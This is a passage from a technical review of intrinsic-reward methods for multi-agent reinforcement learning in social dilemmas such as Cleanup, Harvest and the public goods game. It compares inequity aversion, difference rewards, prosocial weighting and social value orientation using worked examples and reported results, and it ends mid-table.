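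If the agent stays ahead of all the others during this time, the guilt term subtracts a total of 0.05 × 28.6, or about 1.4, before discounting. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the total is about 1.1. Both totals exceed the apple's reward of 1, so the agent loses by eating it.

An agent that is ahead of only some of the others receives a smaller penalty. If two agents out of five clean the river and the other three eat equal amounts, each eater is ahead of two of the four other agents. Its penalty per apple falls to 0.7, and eating is worthwhile. If three clean and two eat, the penalty is 1.07 and eating is no longer worthwhile. Guilt is therefore strongest when a few agents eat while most others work.

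The effects of α and β depend heavily on how fast the smoothed reward fades, so comparing their values between papers makes little sense without knowing that rate. Demir and colleagues use λ = 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.99, so one apple adds about 9 in total to the smoothed reward, and a β of 0.05 takes away less than half the apple's value. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the old value by 0.975 at each step, so one apple adds 40, and the same β would take away 2, twice the apple's value.

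### The 2018 experiments

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on Cleanup and Harvest with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard deep learning algorithm. One part of each agent's network chooses actions and another estimates future reward, which makes the learning signal less noisy. Each agent had 24 copies playing separate games in parallel to collect experience faster. The baseline agents used the same algorithm but learned from extrinsic rewards alone. The researchers tried a range of inequity-aversion weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

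The baseline agents failed to find a good outcome in either game. Guilt and envy each helped mainly in one of them:

| | Agents with guilt | Agents with envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large gain in collective return | No gain |
| Harvest | Small gain, with all five agents | Much larger gain, even with one agent in five |

In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had the guilt term, they settled into a division of labour. Two agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste, and the group collected a large total reward without relying on fines. But the method worked only when a large share of the group had the guilt term.

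In Harvest, a single envious agent could make the whole group's behaviour sustainable, even though the other four had no intrinsic reward. It fined agents that overharvested, and they learned to eat more slowly. But the fines that saved the apples also took away a great deal of the group's reward.

Both results fit what Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts about numbers, with guilt needing many agents and punishment needing only one.

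The researchers also checked whether the two terms had the intended effect outside a social dilemma. They built three small games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Selfish players should give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. In each version two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and one of them had a button:

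- In Dictate apples, all the apples began in one room, and the agent there could send whatever it had not yet eaten to the other room.
- In Give apples, one agent had twice as many apples as the other and could add more to the other's room at no cost to itself.
- In Take apples, the agent with fewer apples could remove all the uncollected apples from the other room, and got none of them.

A selfish agent gains nothing by pressing the button in any of these games, and the baseline agents did not press it. Agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often in Dictate apples and Give apples, even though in Dictate apples they could only lose reward by doing so. Envious agents pressed it in Take apples, destroying the other agent's reward without gaining any. The envy term does not specifically favour cooperation, because an agent that is behind can close the gap either by catching up or by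 reducing the other agent's reward.

### Testing the role of timing

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion helps with both collective action and credit assignment over time. They call it an "early warning system" for credit assignment because an agent that grabs apples immediately earns more than the others, long before the orchard fails. The penalty therefore comes soon after the action that caused it.

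Inequity aversion stopped helping when the intrinsic reward was delayed. In Cleanup, delaying the guilt penalty eliminated the gain in collective return. In Harvest, agents no longer learned to police effectively when the envy penalty was delayed. To learn whom to fine and when, an envious agent needs to receive the penalty while another agent is overharvesting.

If inequity aversion worked only by changing which policy earns the most reward, delaying the penalties modestly should matter little, since the agent would still receive the same ones. The result is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show that the changed payoffs are unnecessary. A late penalty also follows whatever the agent is doing by then, so the agent could learn to avoid the wrong action, and that alone could spoil learning.

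### Why guilt suits Cleanup and envy suits Harvest

Guilt directly makes defecting less rewarding, because an agent that gets ahead by defecting loses some of its own reward. Guilt changes incentives only for the agents that have the guilt term, which is why many agents must have it.

Envy works indirectly, through other agents. Suppose one agent in Harvest has a smoothed reward of 10 and the other four have 0. With α = 5, an envious agent among those four loses 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 on that step. If it fines the leader, its own smoothed reward falls to −1 and the leader's falls to −40. The envious agent then loses 3.75 for being slightly behind the three others and 1 for the fine, a total of 4.75 instead of 12.5. A selfish agent in the same position would just lose 1 by fining the leader.

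The fine changes the incentives of any agent it can hit, including purely selfish ones. An agent fined once for every 50 extra apples gains nothing from them. According to Hughes and colleagues, fines may also work early in training because an agent that starts out cooperative has to learn how to defect well, and its first attempts are clumsy. Even a modest punishment can outweigh the reward from those attempts, so the agent never gets good at defecting.

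These routes suit different games because Cleanup requires agents to do something and Harvest requires them to hold back. In Cleanup, when an agent with guilt is ahead of the others, it can reduce its penalty by eating less, but it soon learns that cleaning the river is quicker, because more apples then grow for the others to eat and their rewards rise. The guilt term therefore gives a clear signal in favour of cleaning.

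Envy gives no such signal in Cleanup. Fines can lower the reward for staying in the field, but they don't raise the reward for cleaning or show an agent that has never cleaned that it should. Envy also penalises the cleaners, because they fall behind the agents who stay and eat. Fehr and Schmidt found the same effect in the public goods game without punishment, where a stronger aversion to being exploited makes cooperation harder to sustain.

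In Harvest, a fine can teach restraint directly. When an agent takes apples too fast and gets ahead, an envious agent fines it, and the fined agent learns to hold back at that time and place. The envious agent can do this without understanding how orchards regrow, because it only has to fine whoever is ahead, which tends to be whoever has eaten fastest.

Hughes and colleagues describe the guilt signal in Harvest as noisy because who is ahead at a given moment depends on the exact arrangement of apples around each agent, which changes quickly. An agent may be ahead because it took the last apple in a patch or because it happened to be standing in a dense one. Even if the noise were averaged out, neither guilt nor envy would penalise any of the five agents when they all strip the orchard at the same speed, because they would be equal.

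*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found a similar result in Harvest with its own version of these preferences. Making agents less selfish removed the damage, while making them care about fairness only reduced it.

Envy's failure to produce cooperation in Cleanup would surprise an economist. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma in which players can punish others at little loss to themselves, and in Fehr and Schmidt's model one envious player can sustain full cooperation in such a dilemma. Human groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment came close to full cooperation. But those people knew what contributing meant and could do it with a single decision. An agent in Cleanup has to discover cleaning by trial and error, and being fined for other things doesn't help it do so. The payoffs may allow cooperation that the agents never learn, much as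 some agents in the earlier two-player games failed to cooperate because the skill it required was hard to learn.

### How far the results carry over

The conference reviewers of the paper by Hughes and colleagues raised doubts that still matter. One asked why a designer who controls every agent would use inequity aversion instead of optimising the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues reply in the published version that training on group reward can produce lazy agents, which let the others do the work. The same reviewer worried that if a designer controls only some of the agents, guilt would make those agents easy to exploit. Another reviewer was not convinced that the method would help beyond selected games and settings.

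Later work with a different algorithm and a larger group gives the method some support in Harvest. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents by deep Q-learning, each from its own experience. Their version of Harvest has no fines, but agents can remove one another from play for 25 steps. When all the agents had the same abilities and rewards, those with inequity aversion did better than selfish ones. The researchers used both terms, with α = 3 and β = 0.05, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

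Inequity-averse agents needed very different weights in Coins, a game with only two agents. Each agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A search for the best settings gave α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. Envy is much weaker than in Harvest, and guilt is stronger than envy, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people. A designer therefore can't assume that α = 5 and β = 0.05 will work in a new game.

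The form of the penalty has proved easier to transfer than the weights. In a 2025 study of Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues applied it to reputation instead of apples. They gave agents an intrinsic reward that mainly penalised having a worse reputation than their peers and, to a lesser extent, being exploited by peers who cooperated much less.

Wang and colleagues tried evolving the weights. They replaced the fixed formula with a very small neural network that computes an intrinsic reward from every agent's smoothed reward. Its parameters play roughly the role of α and β. In one version, the network used the agents' estimates of future reward instead of their recent rewards. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played Cleanup and Harvest. Reinforcement learning trained the agents' policies quickly, while evolution changed the intrinsic rewards much more slowly.

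According to Hughes and colleagues' summary in the 2025 study, altruistic motivations could evolve when the fitness of everyone in a group was tied together, but not when each agent's fitness depended only on its own reward. In Wang's version of the shared-fitness setting, all five agents in a game share one reward network, whose fitness is the group's total return.

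## Where inequity aversion fails, and the repairs proposed

The 2018 experiments tested inequity aversion under favourable conditions. All the agents in a group had the same abilities and could see one another's recent rewards, and the researchers had searched for weights that worked. Hughes and colleagues still admitted several weaknesses, and later papers found others by removing these conditions.

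### Exploitation and waste

Guilt gives an agent no reason to act against another agent that is ahead of it. A selfish agent can therefore eat the apples that guilty agents make possible by cleaning, and the guilty agents have no incentive to fine it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required every agent in the group to be guilty.

A simple model in their appendix helps explain this requirement. Suppose that in a large group a cooperator earns c in the short run and a defector earns d, which is more. If a share x of the group cooperates, the average reward is d − x(d − c), so a defector is ahead of the average by x(d − c). Guilt with weight β subtracts βx(d − c) from the defector's reward. Defecting stops being the better choice only when this penalty exceeds d − c, so x must be above 1/β.

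The β in this model has to be the total weight over the whole time that an apple stays in the smoothed reward. With the 2018 weight of 0.05, that total was about 1.4 in the earlier worked example, so roughly 70 per cent of the group would have to cooperate. Selfish agents don't incur the penalty, so the cooperators must be guilty agents, about 35 in a group of 50. This is a rough estimate because the model keeps c and d fixed, while in Cleanup the payoffs depend on how many agents clean.

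Envy needs far fewer agents, but each fine reduces the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples. Hughes's group calls the resulting cooperation in Harvest "grossly inefficient" and notes that people in laboratory games also lose a lot to punishment.

Fines did even more damage in a recent experiment. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026) trained groups of seven agents on a version of Harvest with the same fines. Inequity-averse agents that saw one another's rewards had an average collective return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can make this return negative. Results varied enormously across the eight runs, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run.

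The 2018 paper addresses these problems only by suggesting that a hybrid method will probably be necessary at scale. Four later papers propose repairs for other weaknesses, but every agent in a group uses the same method in their experiments, so none of them tests whether a selfish agent could exploit the rest.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a sign that somebody is defecting. That makes sense only if agents that behave alike also earn alike. Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison, with the first prisoner's listed first:

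| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The second prisoner's best outcome is worse than the first prisoner's worst. If the first cooperates, the second gains 1 by defecting. With an envy weight of α = 1, it gains 4, because defecting also narrows the gap from five years to two. A first prisoner with the guilt term is penalized for being ahead, even though the second has just exploited it.

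The proposed correction compares each agent's smoothed reward with that agent's own range:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢ,min) / (eᵢ,max − eᵢ,min),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards the agent has had so far. On this scale, mutual cooperation gives both prisoners 0.67, so neither pays a penalty. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector has 1 and the cooperator has 0.

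The researchers also multiplied α and β by a separate number for each agent, so that a designer can hold more influential agents to a stricter standard. In another change, each agent receives rescaled rewards only from agents within view, and passes on the latest values it has for the rest. Agents then don't need to see all rewards at every step, though they still have to share their own.

They tested the method on Coins with two agents and on Harvest with ten, divided into two types. In one version of Harvest, each apple was worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With the correction, both types harvested and attacked one another less.

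The same experiment included social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own departs from a target. Under it, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward ones, which narrowed the gap. The correction stopped this targeting too. In another version, five agents had a wider beam. Inequity aversion increased the differences between these agents and the rest, and the corrected method removed them. In Coins, both agents learned to leave each other's coins alone faster with the corrected method than with ordinary inequity aversion.

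The improvement appeared in all four unequal versions of the games, with ten runs of each. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the paper presents the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. The paper also tests all three changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The new multipliers add to the values that must be set by hand, and those for inequity aversion range from 4 to 13.5.

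One weakness of the rescaling is that an agent's maximum is the best it has experienced, which may be far below what it could earn if the others behaved better. Suppose that others have always crowded an agent out, so that its smoothed reward has never been above 2. When it reaches 2 it scores 1, and the formula places it ahead of an agent that has 10 now and once had 20. The ranges can still be unfair in this way even if they settle quickly during training, as Demir and colleagues report they did.

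### Looking ahead instead of back

Hughes's group also conceded that their penalties depend on past outcomes rather than predictions, which is a known problem in games with a lot of chance. An agent that has had a few lucky steps is penalized for being ahead even if the others are about to catch up.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which Wei and colleagues presented at a conference in 2022 and posted online in July 2026, uses future rewards instead. For two agents, the utility is

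U = (w R_self^ρ + (1 − w) R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where each R is an agent's discounted reward from the present step onwards. The paper describes these as expected rewards, but in training the agents use the rewards that actually followed. The weight w sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ how much it cares about equality. At ρ = 1 the utility is a plain weighted average, and lower values penalise imbalance more. (The paper says that an agent ignores inequality at ρ = 0, but by its own formula this happens at ρ = 1.)

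The table shows the effect when two agents have 20 units between them and w is 0.3:

| Own reward | Other's reward | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 5 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

With altruism alone, the agent's best option is to give everything away. At ρ = 0.2, the value used in Cleanup, that becomes a bad option, though the agent still prefers the other agent to have somewhat more.

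Wei and colleagues compared this utility with inequity aversion in pairs of agents. In a difficult version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten trials with the new utility and in two of ten with inequity aversion. Pairs earned 0.31 per step with the new utility and 0.14 with inequity aversion. With a reliable beam, both agents cleaned in six trials with the new utility and in three with inequity aversion. In Harvest, pairs earned 0.72 per step with the new utility and 0.43 with inequity aversion, but each method was run only once.

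These results are not decisive. In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents did worse than selfish ones, which earned 0.49. The paper gives the tuned settings for its own utility but not the weights used for the inequity-averse agents, so poor weights may explain part of the difference. Cleanup is also a milder dilemma with two players. In all ten trials with selfish pairs, one of the two agents cleaned, whereas Guo and colleagues' selfish learners earned nothing in the standard game.

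The only test with five agents was the Harvest experiment mentioned earlier, in which a concern for fairness reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Even this reduction required an extreme setting, ρ = −10, and the experiment had no inequity-averse group for comparison. The paper also mentions that its agents tend not to punish free riders, which avoids the losses from fines but leaves the group without a deterrent.

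### Doing without the others' rewards

An agent with this utility still has to know every other agent's reward. A simulation can easily supply that information, but agents such as self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to share it. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues proposed having each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience.

Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have earned in the other's place. If the same events earn the same reward for everyone, this estimate approximates the other's true reward. The agent builds smoothed rewards from these estimates and calculates the usual penalties.

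During training, the method instead gives each agent everything the others observe and do, and in the main experiments each agent could see the whole map. Each agent must also run its model on every other agent's data, so the total computation grows with the square of the group size.

The researchers also added a look-ahead. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing yet, so an agent that has been eating apples seems far ahead, even though apples will soon grow for both. In tuning runs with true rewards and a strong guilt weight, agents stopped eating altogether. The look-ahead adds the agent's own estimate of the future reward available from the other's position, so a cleaner no longer seems so far behind.

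The table gives the collective return, with the return of the worst-off agent in brackets. "Benevolent" agents give weight to the others' average reward but not to inequality. In the last row, the estimates affect only how strongly learning reinforces each action, not the agent's reward.

| | Cleanup, 5 agents | Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
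| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Benevolent, estimates | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |

Benevolent agents that used estimated rewards instead of true ones had a 16 per cent lower return in Cleanup and a 37 per cent lower return in Harvest, though the worst-off agent did better. Inequity-averse agents had a higher return with estimates. This doesn't show that estimates are better than true rewards, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their return in five-agent Cleanup. In Harvest, tuning had also chosen a weaker envy weight for the inequity-averse agents with estimates, so they had less reason to fire.

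The gain in Cleanup disappeared when agents saw only the 15 × 15 squares around them, as in the 2018 experiments. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead then earned nothing, or about 400 if their networks had memory. The reward estimates were still almost perfect. The look-ahead caused the failure because it had to evaluate positions using parts of the map that the agent had never seen from those positions. Agents with true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, compared with 573 without it. Benevolent agents that used the estimates kept their return of about 1,280.

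Group size mattered too, and not always in the same direction. These are the collective returns of inequity-averse agents in Cleanup when they could see the whole map:

| Agents | True rewards | Estimates and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 820 | 664 |
| 5 | 964 | 1,353 |
| 7 | 345 | 1,006 |

With seven agents, estimates without the look-ahead gave 1,069, so the look-ahead can't explain the advantage there. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that in a larger group each agent has more agents it can fall behind, but they say they have not isolated the cause. Their explanation doesn't fit the seven-agent result with true rewards, where the chosen envy weight was zero, so agents weren't penalized for being behind. In Harvest with nine agents, both versions ended thousands of points below zero.

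The researchers also tested the case where the estimates are wrong because agents value things differently. Two of the five agents in Cleanup earned 2 for each apple instead of 1. The worst-off inequity-averse agent earned 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards. With estimates, agents of both types ate about the same number of apples, so the high-value agents earned roughly twice the reward. An agent that applies its own reward model to everyone in effect compares how many apples each agent eats, which avoids some of the problems that unequal reward scales cause.

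In their third game, Escape Room, inequity aversion could not correct unfairness that built up over many episodes. In a group of five, three agents must each lose 1 point to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Inequity-averse agents reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three held the lever every time. The smoothed rewards reset with each episode, so the penalties did not reflect this history. When the researchers added a running record of past episodes, every agent's average reward was positive, but the total fell to about 13. The agents now shared the job but had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so the wrong number often held the lever.

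The researchers tested groups of two to twelve agents in Escape Room. Inequity-averse agents reached the best total at every size from three to twelve when their reward used estimates. When it used true rewards instead, groups of ten earned 3.8 out of a possible 45.

### Taking the weights from human data

All of these methods have weights that someone must choose. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one of these weights in people. They used existing data on 40 participants, who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and rated their happiness every few rounds. The calculation uses only the participants' choices, outcomes and ratings, although they did the task in a brain scanner.

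The guilt weight is the extra drop in a participant's happiness after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, rather than the partner, made the choice. The estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −13 to 16. The data are therefore compatible with no guilt or with much more than estimated. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting guess.

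They then trained two agents on a similar lottery, with the agents taking turns choosing for both. If the chooser took the risky option and its partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average, the chooser lost the shortfall multiplied by the guilt weight.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 |

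People chose the safe option 48 per cent of the time, and the calibrated weight came closest to that rate. But safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, so a simple search would have found a value near this one. The study used one training run per weight, which makes the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 hard to trust. The calibrated agents earned the least in total, so matching human choices did not help the pair.

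The close match with human behaviour also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The weight of 1.118 is a number of points on a happiness scale from 0 to 100, but in the agents' reward it multiplies a shortfall in payoff. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same answers would have given a weight of 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved almost selfishly.

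For these reasons, the calibration gives no usable weight for Cleanup or Harvest, and Mehta and Shah tested neither. Guilt in their lottery follows a single choice, whereas the penalty in Cleanup and Harvest accumulates for as long as an agent stays ahead. If a designer used a weight of 1.118 instead of 0.05, with the smoothing from the earlier example, an agent ahead of all the others would lose about 32 in reward for each apple it ate. Mehta and Shah limit their claims to settings that closely match the human task.

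## Rewarding agents for the group's results

Inequity aversion penalises differences between agents' rewards, so a group whose members all earn equally low rewards incurs no penalty. A more direct remedy is to reward agents for how well the group does. The simplest version gives every agent the same reward, and the most elaborate ones let agents learn how much of their own reward to pass on to others.

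### Team reward

With a team reward, every agent receives the group's total or its average. In the public goods game, if n of the N agents give, the group's total is N + n(k − 1). An agent that receives the total therefore gains k − 1 by giving, whatever the others do, so giving is dominant whenever k is above 1. If agents receive the average instead, every reward is divided by N, but giving is still dominant.

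When all agents have the same reward, none of them can gain at the group's expense, and the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. But bad equilibria can remain. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is still an equilibrium because a player that cooperates alone lowers the pair's total from 4 to 3.

A team reward also makes credit assignment harder, because each agent's reward depends on what all its teammates do. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. When they trained two agents as a single learner choosing a joint action, often only one became active. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration interferes and lowers the team reward, so the second agent learns to do very little. In the paper's example, two football players are rewarded for the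 number of goals. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so it learns to stop shooting.

Another problem is that independent learners with a team reward receive rewards for events they can't see. In one of the games, Fetch, the team earns 5 points whenever either agent delivers an item, but each agent sees only four squares ahead and two to either side. If an agent is turning on the spot when its teammate makes a delivery out of view, it receives the 5 points as if turning had earned them.

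Sunehag and colleagues kept the team reward and changed how agents learn from it. During training, a value-decomposition network estimates the team's future reward as a sum with one part for each agent:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂),

where hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training adjusts both parts until their sum predicts the team reward. Neither part can use the other agent's observations, so each comes to predict mainly the rewards that its own agent brings in. After training, each agent simply takes the action with the highest value in its own part.

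Across seven two-player tasks, with ten runs each, value decomposition did much better than either the single joint learner or independent learners. However, in a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network weights. The tasks were purely cooperative, so the experiments show that value decomposition helps with learning but don't test it on a social dilemma.

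A team reward can also produce very unequal outcomes, because it depends only on the total. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) trained five agents on Cleanup to maximise the group's return. In every run, three agents ate apples while the other two cleaned the river and earned nothing for themselves.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays an agent only for its own effect on the group:

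Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

Here G is the group's total, z is the set of all the agents' actions, and z₋ᵢ is z with agent i's action replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing.

In the public goods game, the natural default is to keep the unit. If agent i is one of n givers, the group's total is N + n(k − 1). If it had kept its unit, the total would be N + (n − 1)(k − 1). The agent's reward for contributing is the difference, k − 1, whatever N is, and its reward for keeping is always 0. With k = 2, a contribution earns 1 in a group of five or five hundred.

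The table compares the two rewards with five agents and k = 2:

| Others who give | Team reward: give / keep | Difference reward: give / keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 5 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 8 / 7 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 10 / 9 | 1 / 0 |

Giving always earns an agent 1 more than keeping. But an agent with a team reward gets 9 for keeping when everyone else gives and only 6 for giving when nobody else does. It therefore has to learn the effect of its own choice despite the variation that the others cause, which grows with group size. The difference reward removes this variation entirely in this game.

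The difference reward and the team reward always rank an agent's actions the same way, because the term that the difference reward subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's own action. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls any reward aligned with the group's objective in this way "factored". For the same reason, a difference reward keeps the bad equilibria of a team reward. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with defection as the default, a player gets a difference reward of −1 for cooperating when the other player defects, and 0 for defecting.

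Wolpert and Tumer developed difference rewards in research on what they called collective intelligence. They named the version above the "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes one of their test cases, the bar problem, in which 168 agents each choose a night of the week to visit a bar. The value of a night depends on how many agents come.

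*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compares three rewards on this problem. When all seven nights counted equally, the best arrangement had six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. Agents with the difference reward found this arrangement, and the group earned an average of 13.05. Agents that divided each night's reward equally among those present spread themselves evenly over the week, and the group earned only 3.25. Agents with a team reward also reached the best arrangement, but slowly, because the many other agents "diluted" the signal about each agent's own choice.

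Dividing the reward equally creates a dilemma much like overfishing. In a version where only one night had any value, every agent gained by attending that night, but the crowding reduced the total reward they shared.

The bar problem also shows how a difference reward can need less information than a team reward. An agent's choice affects only the night it attends, so the other six nights cancel when the designer subtracts one total from the other. The agent only needs to know how many others came that night. By contrast, *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that routers in a large network would need to know the entire network's throughput at every step to receive a team reward.

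Another version, the "aristocrat" utility, replaces the default with an average over the actions the agent might have taken. If giving and keeping are equally likely, a contribution in the public goods game earns (k − 1)/2 and keeping loses the same amount, so the gap is again k − 1. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents learn more easily from this reward, but it is harder to calculate. Agogino and Tumer later developed visualisations to help designers choose among such rewards, according to Gemp's group.

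All of this work assumes that one designer sets every agent's reward, knows the group's objective, and can work out what would have happened without a given action. The last assumption is easy to satisfy in a one-shot game with a known formula but very hard to satisfy in a Markov game. Sunehag and colleagues note that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowing the system's state.

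In Cleanup, for example, cleaning earns nothing if the designer compares the group's reward with and without an action only on the step when it happens, because the apples grow later. To capture the full effect, the designer could rerun the rest of the episode without that action. With five agents and 1,000 steps, that would take 5,000 reruns per episode, and rerunning an episode is usually impossible outside a simulator.

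### Prosocial weighting

Prosocial weighting needs no counterfactual. It mixes an agent's own reward with the average reward of the others:

Uᵢ = (1 − p)rᵢ + p r̄₋ᵢ.

An agent with p = 0 is selfish. With five agents, p = 0.8 gives each agent's reward the same weight, which makes U equal to the group's average. OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. According to Gemp and colleagues, its designers gradually raised a "team spirit" setting by hand during training, which lowered the weight on an agent's own reward from 0.76 to the equal share of 0.2.

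In the public goods game, giving changes an agent's own payoff by a − 1 and each other agent's by a. An agent therefore gains by giving if p is above 1 − a, which is 0.6 for a = 0.4. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, guilt must exceed the same threshold, but a guilty agent gives only if enough others do, while a sufficiently prosocial agent gives regardless of what others do. A group of such prosocial agents can't get stuck with nobody giving, but selfish agents can exploit any of them.

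Exploitation is less of a problem in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied how prosocial weighting affects which equilibrium learners reach. Two players each hunt a stag or forage. Suppose one player's payoffs are:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
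|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2 | −2 |
| Forage | 1 | 1 |

A selfish player hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 0.75. A player with p = 0.5 also counts the harm it does by foraging while its partner hunts. Its payoff for hunting becomes 2 if the partner hunts and −0.5 if the partner forages, and its payoff for foraging becomes −0.5 if the partner hunts and 1 if the partner forages. It therefore hunts if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 0.375, so the pair can start with much more pessimistic expectations and still end up hunting together.

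Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that this holds generally in two-player games of this type. Making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the players converge on hunting, and above some level of p in one player, hunting is the only outcome. With the payoffs above, that level is p = 1, where a player ignores its own reward. In their experiments, which used p = 0.5, making one player prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

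The objection that a self-interested owner would refuse an intrinsic reward applies in full to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only partly to a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, an owner who makes its own agent prosocial can expect more extrinsic reward in the long run if the partner adapts. If the partner keeps foraging instead of hunting, the prosocial agent would do better to be selfish.

A single prosocial agent had much less influence in some larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested five agents on a network, each choosing one action to play against all its neighbours. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted when that agent was in the centre and the other four were connected only to it, but made little difference when all five were connected to one another.

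In another five-player game, even making every player prosocial failed. Each player chose an effort eᵢ from 0 to 5 and received A × min(e) − eᵢ, so the project's success depended on the lowest effort. The players still coordinated poorly when A was high. If two or more players make the lowest effort, no single player can help the group by trying harder, even if they care about the others' rewards.

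A prosocial agent's effect also depended on how easily the agents could discover cooperation by chance. In a two-player game where both players gained by waiting for plants to mature, one prosocial agent helped because its partner could easily learn to wait too. It helped little in a game where the players had to step on a moving stag at the same moment. The stag chased the closer agent, which usually met it alone and learned to run away.

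Peysakhovich and Lerer kept p at or below 0.5 because, in a two-player game, an agent within that limit gives up some of its own reward only if the pair's total rises. A more selfless agent may settle on behaviour that is bad for both itself and the pair. They also warn that including other agents' rewards adds noise, which can slow learning when an agent has little effect on those rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested "benevolent" agents that used a similar rule. It had the same weakness as a team reward, because in Cleanup the group earned a high total while the worst-off agent got nothing.

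### Social value orientation

Social value orientation gives an agent a target for how rewards are divided between itself and the others. The concept comes from psychology, where it describes how people prefer to allocate resources. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ).

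| Own reward | Others' average | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0° |
| 3 | 1 | 18° |
| 5 | 5 | 45° |
| 1 | 3 | 72° |
| 0 | 10 | 90° |

The agent then learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ_target − θ|,

where w sets how much the target matters. As with inequity aversion, the angle uses smoothed rewards. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with 45° wants equality, and one with 90° wants the others to have everything.

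The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. It is 45° whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100, so an intrinsic reward with a 45° target doesn't favour the richer group. That may be one reason agents with that target did so badly in Cleanup.

McKee and colleagues tested whether a population whose members have different targets does better than a uniform one. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. They trained 12 uniform populations for each game and 80 mixed ones, whose members had targets scattered around an average. The table gives the collective return, with equality in brackets.

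| Population | Target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
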